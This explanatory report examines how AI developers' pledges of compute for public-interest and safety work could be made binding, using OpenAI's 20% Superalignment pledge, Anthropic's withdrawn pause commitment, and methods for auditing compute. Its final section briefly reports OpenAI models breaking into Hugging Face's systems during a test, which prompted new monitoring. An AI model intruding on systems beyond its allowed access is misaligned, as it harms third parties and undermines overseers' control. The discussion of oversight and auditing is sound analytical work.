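# How AI developers' pledges of compute for public-interest analysis could be made binding

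## What a compute pledge is and why a race makes it hard to keep

A compute pledge is a promise by an AI company to set aside part of its computing power for a stated purpose, such as safety research or work for the public. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which engineers count in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in arithmetic operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers could make such a pledge. Developers are companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. They use compute to train a model and then more for inference, which is running the trained model to produce answers or do work.

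Automated labour is work that AI systems now do through inference and that people would otherwise have to do. A developer with a large stock of chips can supply a lot of it. Some could go to public-interest analysis, meaning forecasting, policy analysis, risk assessment and similar work done for the public or its institutions, not for the developer's advantage. The pledged share is the fraction of compute or automated labour that a developer promises to a stated purpose.

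The compute pledges known so far are for safety research, not forecasting or policy analysis. The best known is OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for work on controlling very capable AI. These are the closest evidence on how pledges for public-interest analysis might work, but the match is imperfect because a developer benefits from safety research in ways it would not benefit from forecasting for a ministry.

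### What the developer would hand over

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes two kinds of work that would qualify. One is automated forecasting, in which AI systems assign well-calibrated probabilities to future events and earn trust by building a record that people can check. The other is policy advice, in which models estimate a rule's likely effects before a government adopts it, or find existing rules the government should roll back. A health ministry might receive weekly odds on the spread of a new virus. A parliamentary committee might receive, overnight, an estimate of who would lose money under a draft benefits bill.

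The developer could state its promise in chip-hours, in tokens or in finished work. Chip-hours are the easiest to count, but a ministry can't do much with chips unless it also has a good model to run on them. A developer could also supply all the promised hours on its oldest hardware.

Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes, and inference is usually priced by the token. Those prices fall quickly. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens at launch, and by March 2025 a better model cost around $0.04, a 500-fold drop. They estimate that inference efficiency improves about tenfold a year and that the stock of compute for inference grows about 2.5-fold. If a developer follows those trends and promises a fixed number of tokens equal to 2% of what it can produce in the first year, the same number will be 0.08%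 of what it can produce a year later. A pledge of a fixed number of chip-hours would fall from 2% to 0.8%. A pledge therefore has to be a percentage if it is meant to give the public a steady share of a growing resource.

A pledge of finished work comes closest to what a ministry wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and a pledge could use the same unit, such as the work of 500 analysts for a year. However, a developer could meet such a pledge with lower-quality work. Tillman (2026) describes test-time scaling, which means using more compute to answer a question in order to get a better result. A developer can do the reverse and deliver every promised report with a tenth of the compute behind each. Forecasts offer some protection because a ministry can score them once it knows the outcome, but it can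 rarely do that with policy advice.

### Why the promise weakens when AI does AI research

Until recently, a chip-hour had limited value to a developer's research without a person to design the experiment, write the code and read the results. As AI systems take over those jobs, the developer can use the chip-hour that would have produced a forecast for the ministry to run an AI researcher instead. Switching requires only new instructions, because both tasks use the same chips and the same model.

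The change is well under way. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code is only one part of research, but it used to take a lot of highly paid people's time.

Race pressure is the incentive to move resources into one's own research because rivals are doing so, and it makes a compute pledge harder to keep. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accepted that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Giving up 2% of compute is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing AI development as a whole, but a developer that feels it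 can't lose a month may still be tempted to take those chips back.

The public would most need the analysis, including forecasts for governments, in the months when each chip-hour is worth most to the developer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI-driven research to force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, and they think getting AI help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful.

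Uncertainty about who will win the race is a reason to sign pledges early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rival countries could agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will get there first, whereas a winner would have no incentive to agree. Something similar should hold between companies. A developer that doesn't know whether it will be leading in two years can pledge a share of its future compute fairly easily. But the pledge must still hold once the developer finds out whether it is leading.

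### The credible-commitment problem

A promise is hard to believe when everyone can see that the person making it will want to break it later. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. Schelling (1956) gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). He argued that the person making the promise must voluntarily and irreversibly give up some freedom of choice. For example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $20,000 in total, and the seller can see that.

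Schelling applies the same logic to promises, using the example of a corporation's legal right to be sued. A company that can't be sued can't credibly promise to repay a loan, so it won't get one. By this standard, a developer that announces a compute pledge in a blog post and gives nobody the right to enforce it has given up very little of its freedom to break the pledge.

A developer that breaks its pledge could still lose its reputation. Schelling argues that many agreements hold only because each side values future deals more than the gain from cheating once. But reputation can enforce a compute pledge only if outsiders learn both what the developer promised and what it delivered, and they normally can't see how a developer allocates its chips. Future deals with disappointed ministries may also matter little to a developer that thinks the race could end with one company far ahead of the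 rest.

The economist Oliver Williamson studied the same problem in trade. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines the use of "hostages" to support exchange. Rulers once exchanged actual people, whereas a firm can put up something valuable, such as a bond, that it stands to lose if it breaks the agreement. Williamson observed that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. For example, a supplier that has built a plant suited to only one customer would find it expensive to abandon that customer.

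Compute has almost none of this stickiness. In the terms of Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), AI chips are a generic asset rather than a specific one, because they lose no value when the developer moves them from the ministry's forecasts to its own experiments. A compute pledge therefore has a hostage only if somebody deliberately adds one. Williamson also points out that all complex contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, and that parties abandon the spirit of cooperation when a high-stakes disturbance occurs. A race to automate AI research is probably as big a disturbance as a compute contract could face.

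A penalty in the contract also won't deter a developer that expects it to go unenforced. A ministry that relies on the developer's model for its daily work may decide, after a breach, that it would rather accept half the promised analysis than go to court.

### What a binding pledge needs

A pledge is binding when the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, because someone else can detect the breach and act on it. Schelling's and Williamson's arguments together imply that a binding pledge needs a defined quantity of compute, a recipient entitled to it, an observer, a penalty, and no way for the developer to withdraw without losing much.

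Schelling gives an example of a promise that was not believable because it lacked a defined quantity. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid, said it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promise to spend "more" on public-interest analysis has the same defect. It also invites relabelling, which means meeting a pledge by counting work that the developer would have done anyway. A developer that already publishes reports on AI risk could meet its pledge by renaming them.

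The pledged compute has to be owed to a specific recipient. A named agency with a right to 2% of a developer's inference each quarter will notice if it doesn't arrive, and can press a claim. If the promise is to "society", it's unclear who would complain, or to whom.

Someone also has to be able to check whether the developer delivers. Schelling lists promises that no observer could check, such as a country's promise to stimulate exports "as much as possible". His remedy is to write the bargain in terms of something observable, even if the parties care about something else. For a compute pledge, this probably means counting chip-hours or tokens, and accepting that the count doesn't measure whether the forecasts were any good. The developer's own figures are not enough. Schelling suggests proving one's costs or income with books that a reputable firm has audited.

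The developer must be able to pay the penalty. Schelling mentions a contractor with no assets, who can't bind himself because a lawsuit against him would recover nothing. An AI company might sign its pledge through a subsidiary that owns no chips, which would make the pledge about as hard to enforce.

Easy exits are the hardest to rule out because there are so many. A clause may suspend the pledge in case of "business need". The developer may keep the right to decide what counts as compute. Vague wording is also an exit. Schelling describes how a bargainer can undo an opponent's commitment by showing that a phrase such as "proportionate contributions" has several meanings, so that the opponent's audience can no longer tell what would count as keeping it. A developer that wants out could do the same to its own pledge, since "20% of our compute" also has several meanings. Even the house bet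 has an exit, because the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A recipient that depends on the developer's donations might release the developer for even less.

### How large the penalty has to be

A simple test puts these pieces together. Let V be the value to the developer of diverting the pledged compute to its own research, p the probability that somebody both detects the diversion and punishes it, and F the size of the penalty. The pledge holds if

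p × F > V

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and pledges 2% of it, which is $200 million. In a race, suppose each dollar of compute is worth three dollars to the developer's own research. Keeping the pledge then costs it $600 million a year. If the chance of punishment is one in two, the penalty has to be more than $1.2 billion, or six times the face value of the pledge. These numbers are invented, but it's worth seeing how fast the answer moves when they change:

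| Worth of a dollar of compute to the developer | Penalty needed if the chance of punishment is 9 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.22 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| $3 | $0.67 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| $10 | $2.2 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |

The figure in the bottom right corner is twice the developer's entire compute budget. A huge penalty can in theory make up for poor monitoring, but it may not in practice because, as Schelling says of threats in general, one can be so large that nobody believes it. A court or ministry that hesitates to impose a $20 billion fine over $200 million of missing compute lowers p again. Better monitoring looks more promising, at least until auditors catch most breaches.

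Splitting the pledge into smaller instalments also helps. If the developer owes its pledged share quarterly, each instalment has a face value of $50 million, and the penalty for missing one has to exceed $300 million on the middle row's assumptions. The yearly total is unchanged, but a regulator is more likely to impose a penalty of that size, and the first breach comes to light within months. Early detection matters a great deal in a fast race, since a fine that arrives after the race is over may not deter anyone.

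V also depends on spillover, which is how much pledged work also advances the developer's own capabilities. If each dollar of pledged work returns one dollar of value to the developer, keeping the pledge in the example costs $400 million instead of $600 million, and the penalty needed falls to $800 million. Safety research plausibly has a good deal of spillover, because customers pay for models that follow instructions. Estimating odds on a virus for a health ministry has much less. Safety pledges should therefore be easier to keep, so a broken one is a bad sign for public-interest pledges, while a kept one is only a mildly good sign.

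V also depends on what rivals do. A dollar of compute is worth three in a race partly because it puts the developer ahead of somebody. A conditional pledge, which takes effect only if named rivals make the same one, removes some of that advantage. If it reduced the value of a dollar of compute from $3 to $1.50, the penalty needed would halve to $600 million. But each developer would have to trust the others. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and who are both tempted to cheat once the other has paid. He suggests splitting the gift into a series of small contributions, so that neither ever risks more than one of them. Developers could similarly release their pledged compute month by month, provided they could check on each other.

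### Five ways to make it hold

Five mechanisms could help make a compute pledge binding. Under a legal mandate, a legislature sets the share of compute and a regulator fines any developer that falls short. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has proposed a milder approach, using incentives to move compute and talent out of automated AI research that crosses a risk threshold. A contract gives a named recipient the right to sue for the compute or for damages. Under third-party holding, the developer gives the chips, money or usage credits to an independent body in advance, so it can't quietly take them back. Audited usage reports let an outside examiner compare what the developer delivered with what it promised, though someone else has to impose the penalty. A government can also make the pledge a condition of its own contracts or of export licences for AI chips, and take back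 benefits it has already granted (clawback) if the developer doesn't deliver.

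## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, 2023 to 2026

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). The company wanted to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

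The team needed compute because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then scale it up with "vast amounts of compute". Leike seemed pleased with the offer. He tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### How the team ran short

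OpenAI never set the 20% aside, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team who spoke anonymously to Fortune (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team drew its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and its share never came close to 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

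The promise covered four years, but compute was budgeted quarterly, so the team presumably had to win its share again every three months, against colleagues with products to launch. It needed somebody senior to argue for it, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win it compute. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work.

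They disagreed about how much his absence explains the shortage. Five said it got worse after November, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that person is right, OpenAI was already withholding the compute while its chief scientist was still there to ask for it.

The team published a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever formally left the company. Leike resigned two days later and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after it was formed, and reassigned the roughly 25 people still on it.

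### What "20%" could have meant

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed three possibilities: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not say how many chips it had secured, so this comparison assumes 10,000 by July 2023, all running around the clock. The team had 317 days between the pledge and Leike's resignation on May 17, 2024.

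| Reading of the pledge | Chips in the first year | Chip-hours due by May 17, 2024 | Chip-hours due over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 2,000 | 15.2 million | 70.1 million |
| 5% in each year | 500 | 3.8 million | 17.5 million |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 200 | 1.5 million | 17.5 million |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 100 | 0.8 million | 17.5 million |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, the team would have received 20 times as much compute by the time it closed as under the least generous. Even the four-year totals differ by a factor of four, because "20% of the compute" can mean either a fifth of the chips for all four years or a fifth of the computing those chips can do in one year, spread over four.

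All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That clearly breaches the promise on the first reading but not on the last two, under which OpenAI would owe most of the compute between July 2026 and July 2027. On those readings, it still had nine months left to deliver in October 2026.

Many people also heard a bigger promise than OpenAI had made. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would acquire. But OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 2.5-fold a year, 2,000 chips would have fallen from 20% of the total to 8% after one year and about 0.5%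 after four. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise under the most generous of the three readings and still have ended up spending a very small share of its compute on the problem.

### The New Yorker's figures

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker that gave the first numbers for what the team received. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

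The team's researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

The 1% to 2% figure is better supported than the claim about hardware, because four people gave the figure and only one described the hardware. Shorter versions, such as Tech Brew's, leave out this difference. The four may also overlap with Kahn's half-dozen sources, since the team was small and both groups were anonymous, so they shouldn't be counted as ten separate witnesses. The story is believable because Leike publicly complained about compute, under his own name, in 2024.

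If the hardware claim is true, even 1% to 2% overstates the team's share of computing power. For example, if the old chips did a third as much work per hour as the new ones, a team with 2% of the chips would have had well under 1% of the computing power.

The New Yorker's percentages are shares of the company's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of its July 2023 stock. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would have had on average about one and a half times that stock during the team's life, so 1% to 2% of the company's compute would be 1.5% to 3% of the July 2023 stock. That is far below 20%, and roughly 30% to 60% of what the 5% reading requires. It would satisfy the reading that put off most of the compute until the fourth year. The pledge's wording allows such a schedule, but nothing in Kahn's reporting suggests that OpenAI had one, and the team's disbanding in the first year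 makes one seem unlikely.

### Did Altman restate the promise or change it?

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman, asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg reported no figure for how much compute the company had dedicated so far.

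Altman wrote in a post on August 1, which NDTV reproduced, that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last July", to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported this alongside Leike's complaint that the company had not kept its word. If the pledge covered the entire company, as Altman wrote, the treatment of one team did not prove that OpenAI had broken it, because the compute might have gone to other teams.

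The original text partly supported him. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It did not promise the whole 20% to one team.

The new purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It said in the same announcement that the new team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The new wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", covers both. OpenAI could therefore count the compute it already uses to test a chatbot before release, and that testing contributes far more to its products than research on systems that don't exist yet. Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a safety approach with more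 emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical work for future ones.

Altman also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, this made the promise larger, since 20% of a growing stock of compute is more than 20% of the 2023 stock. The senators had already dropped the phrase and widened the purpose to "AI safety" in the question OpenAI was answering.

On balance, Altman changed the promise. He could fairly say that OpenAI always meant other teams to share the compute, but not that the compute was always for safety in general. His statement is also hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic, unless the wider definition made it realistic.

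### The White House commitments

Sixteen days after OpenAI's announcement, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Two of the commitments come closer to public-interest analysis than Superalignment did. In the seventh, the companies promised to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems". In the eighth, they agreed to support AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and early cancer detection, and to help citizens understand the technology. They did not promise a specific amount of money, staff or compute for either commitment.

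In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence it had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest.

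Companies met an average of 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic scored 80% and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 55% on societal-risk research and 35% on society's greatest challenges. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The scoring method explains why OpenAI was at the top a few months after it disbanded Superalignment. Wang and colleagues used only what companies disclosed and deliberately left out press reports, so Kahn's article could not lower the score. They gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing risks from its models. A yes-or-no indicator also gives the same credit for one paper as for a thousand. The method can also understate what a company does. Anthropic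 scored zero on society's greatest challenges, which may only mean that it hadn't published suitable evidence. The scores measure how well companies document their good deeds, so they are a poor guide to how much any company spent.

Wang and colleagues tried in places to guard against relabelling. They did not give Amazon a point for supporting work on society's greatest challenges, because its services to companies in drug development and energy were commercial. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would prove completion, and that companies report what they did, for example after six months. Such reports should make clear whether a company changed its behaviour or only described what it would have done anyway. OpenAI's 20% pledge would have needed the same detail and reporting, even though it contained a number.

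### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a clearer promise than either of these, and withdrew it openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Keeping that promise could have required Anthropic to sacrifice far more than 20% of its compute.

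Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) "currently not possible".

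Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also openly cites race pressure as a reason to withdraw a promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

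The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says its new safety roadmap sets public goals that are "not hard commitments". It also added some pledges to follow the industry recommendations if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals didn't adopt similar commitments. The insider concedes, however, that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The insider is right about the text, but the text is weak because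 a promise that its maker may withdraw under competition offers little protection in a race.

The withdrawal doesn't seem to have done much reputational damage, perhaps because a developer looks little worse than its rivals when they also weaken their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published grades for nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or eliminating earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

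### How the 20% pledge scores

Judged by the five requirements of a binding pledge, OpenAI's promise fails nearly everywhere:

| Requirement | What the 20% pledge had | Could better drafting have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity | A percentage, but no base figure, schedule or type of chip | Yes |
| An entitled recipient | Teams inside OpenAI, with no right to the compute | Only by naming somebody outside |
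| An observer | Nobody outside the company | Partly, with a duty to publish figures |
| A penalty | Damage to reputation | Only if somebody outside could collect it |
| No cheap way out | OpenAI could reinterpret the words or dissolve the team | Partly |

The quantity would have been the easiest part of the promise to fix. OpenAI could have promised 1.1 million chip-hours every quarter, assuming the hypothetical stock of 10,000 chips and the 5% reading. It could have specified chips no older than its average chip and limited their use to research on aligning superintelligent systems, excluding work on current products. The team could then have spotted a shortfall by early October 2023, seven months before Kahn's article. Altman would also have had much less room to broaden the purpose later.

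Without an outside auditor, it was hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and OpenAI made it harder by discouraging the people who knew from talking. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity for criticising the company, and some of Kahn's sources said this was why they stayed anonymous. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. A duty to publish quarterly figures on safety compute would have reduced the public's reliance on people willing to take that risk, although somebody would still have had to check the figures (methods for measuring safety compute are covered later).

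Better wording would have done little to increase the penalty for breaking the promise. The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. If OpenAI delivered 1.5% instead of 20%, it kept about $900 million of compute for other uses. It lost Leike and some goodwill, and five senators sent it a letter. Those consequences may have hurt, but no court or regulator could add to them, because OpenAI had made the promise to itself. The team that was due the compute couldn't sue its own employer for it, and no longer existed after May 2024.

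An outside recipient with a contract would have been in a stronger position. Without a contract, even a precisely worded pledge would have lasted only as long as OpenAI wanted to keep it, because the company could publish a new version. Anthropic, for example, published four more revisions of its policy between April and July 2026.

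## Measuring and auditing how a developer uses its compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research compute that went to safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, it was 12%. A similar figure from OpenAI would have settled much of the argument about its 20% pledge.

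The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research Claude leads and how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment, evaluation and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model). When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic conservatively counted it as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

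### What an auditor could certify today

Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for one week. An auditor with access to those labels could check that Anthropic had added them up correctly and inspect some of the jobs to see whether the labels were fair. But the audit would cover only about 2% of the year. Safety tests before a release could have raised the share that week, and a big training run could have lowered it. Anthropic hadn't promised a particular share, so it had little reason to pick a flattering week. A developer with a pledge to meet would have a reason to do so, and its auditor would need to choose the weeks without warning or count all 52.

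People can also easily lose track of what the 6% is a percentage of. Anthropic's figures of 6% to 12% were shares of its research compute, and they covered much more than monitoring. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring".

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much this matters. On October 26 it filed a registration statement, which a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion (27%) to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free users took at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion (66%) for training,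 research and internal use. If AI research also used about two-thirds of compute in July, 6% of research compute was only about 4% of the total.

The dollar totals are probably the most reliable figures available, because US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a registration statement. But they don't show what share of the spending goes to safety. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan concludes that AI labs don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

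| Statement | What an auditor could certify | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in half a year | The amount, from invoices and leases | How many chip-hours that bought, and on which chips |
| 27% of it went on paying customers | The cost Anthropic booked under that heading | Whether it split the cost of shared chips fairly |
| 6% of research compute went to safety | The arithmetic and a sample of the labels, for one week | The other 51 weeks |
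| 2% went to public-interest analysis (hypothetical) | Nothing, without new records | Whether anyone received it |

The filing also helps estimate how much a developer could gain by breaking a pledge. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue from the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers, or nearly $7 for each dollar. A 2% pledge would have cost it $179 million of compute over the half-year. If it could have sold that compute at the same rate, it would have brought in about $1.2 billion. If the chance of punishment were one in two, the penalty would have to exceed roughly $2.5 billion to outweigh that revenue. The average rate probably overstates what the last 2% of compute would earn, but Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it could have sold at least some of it.

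### From the chips to a percentage

An audit of a pledged share has to start with the developer's total capacity, because a developer that understates its total can meet a 2% pledge with less compute. It could leave out a data centre that a subsidiary leases, or chips it rented for a month. Tom's Hardware lists nine large compute deals in Anthropic's filing, covering chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and notes that the company mentions other deals without describing them. The auditor could ask each supplier in writing how many chip-hours it delivered, much as accountants ask banks to confirm a company's balances. Chips that the developer owns would need a physical count.

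Next the auditor needs a record of what the chips did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Dean and Larsen designed it to verify limits on capabilities research, but an auditor could use the same records to check a pledge. Each entry would give the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and kind of work, such as research, serving customers, internal inference or monitoring. In their invented example, one research job takes 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the entry names the employee who ran it and the training script. The audit would miss any job left out of the database, so the logging software should record jobs automatically rather than rely on staff to report them.

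The company then has to convert compute from different kinds of chips into a common unit and sort the work by purpose. The sorting is much harder. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. People can't label work on that scale one item at a time. An AI system could, but Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today. If the developer's own model applies the labels, the auditor should test it on jobs that people have already labelled.

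Sampling makes the checking manageable. Suppose a developer falsely labels its own research as public-interest analysis in a fraction q of the pledged chip-hours. If an auditor picks n of those hours at random and examines the job behind each, the chance of finding at least one false label is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a tenth of the hours are falsely labelled, 30 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false label. If a twentieth are, 30 checks have a 79% chance and 60 checks have a 95% chance. The auditor should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because sampling jobs would make a large training run no more likely to be checked than a five-minute query. Human reviewers could handle this many checks. Anthropic's staff already look at about 50 high-priority cases a week escalated by its monitoring system.

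The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false label it checks. If the auditor misses half of them, a developer that mislabels a tenth of the hours is as hard to catch as one that mislabels a twentieth would be with a perfect auditor. A single false label could also be an honest mistake, so the pledge should state how many an auditor can find before the developer owes a penalty.

Finally, the auditor compares the logs with cloud bills and electricity use. Bills show what the developer bought, which may differ from what it used. For example, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of use. But if the suppliers confirm a million chip-hours a day and the logs contain only 800,000, the developer has to explain the gap. The chips may have been idle or broken during the missing hours, or they may have run jobs that the developer left out of the logs.

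Electricity use is a rougher check. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a developer that reports a million chip-hours a day should use an average of 62.5 megawatts. A meter reading of 80 megawatts would suggest that it had left out a lot of chips. But a pledge of 2% would account for only 1.25 megawatts, and a hot afternoon could change the cooling load by more than that. Bills and electricity use can verify the total but not the share that went to public-interest analysis, because both would stay about the same if the developer used the pledged hours on the same chips for its own research.

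Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. With additional measures, they think an audit could limit the error to about 6% even then. That might be enough for their purpose, since in their illustration capabilities research falls by 46 percentage points, from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. A public-interest pledge would be far smaller. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company could provide none of the compute in a 2% pledge without an auditor being sure of it. If the error is 6% of the quantity measured, the auditor could tell 2% from 1.8%. A pledge of this size therefore needs either a much more precise audit or a way to measure the pledged work separately from other work.

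### OpenAI's monitoring and the problem of labels

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new system to monitor its riskiest work, after its models broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

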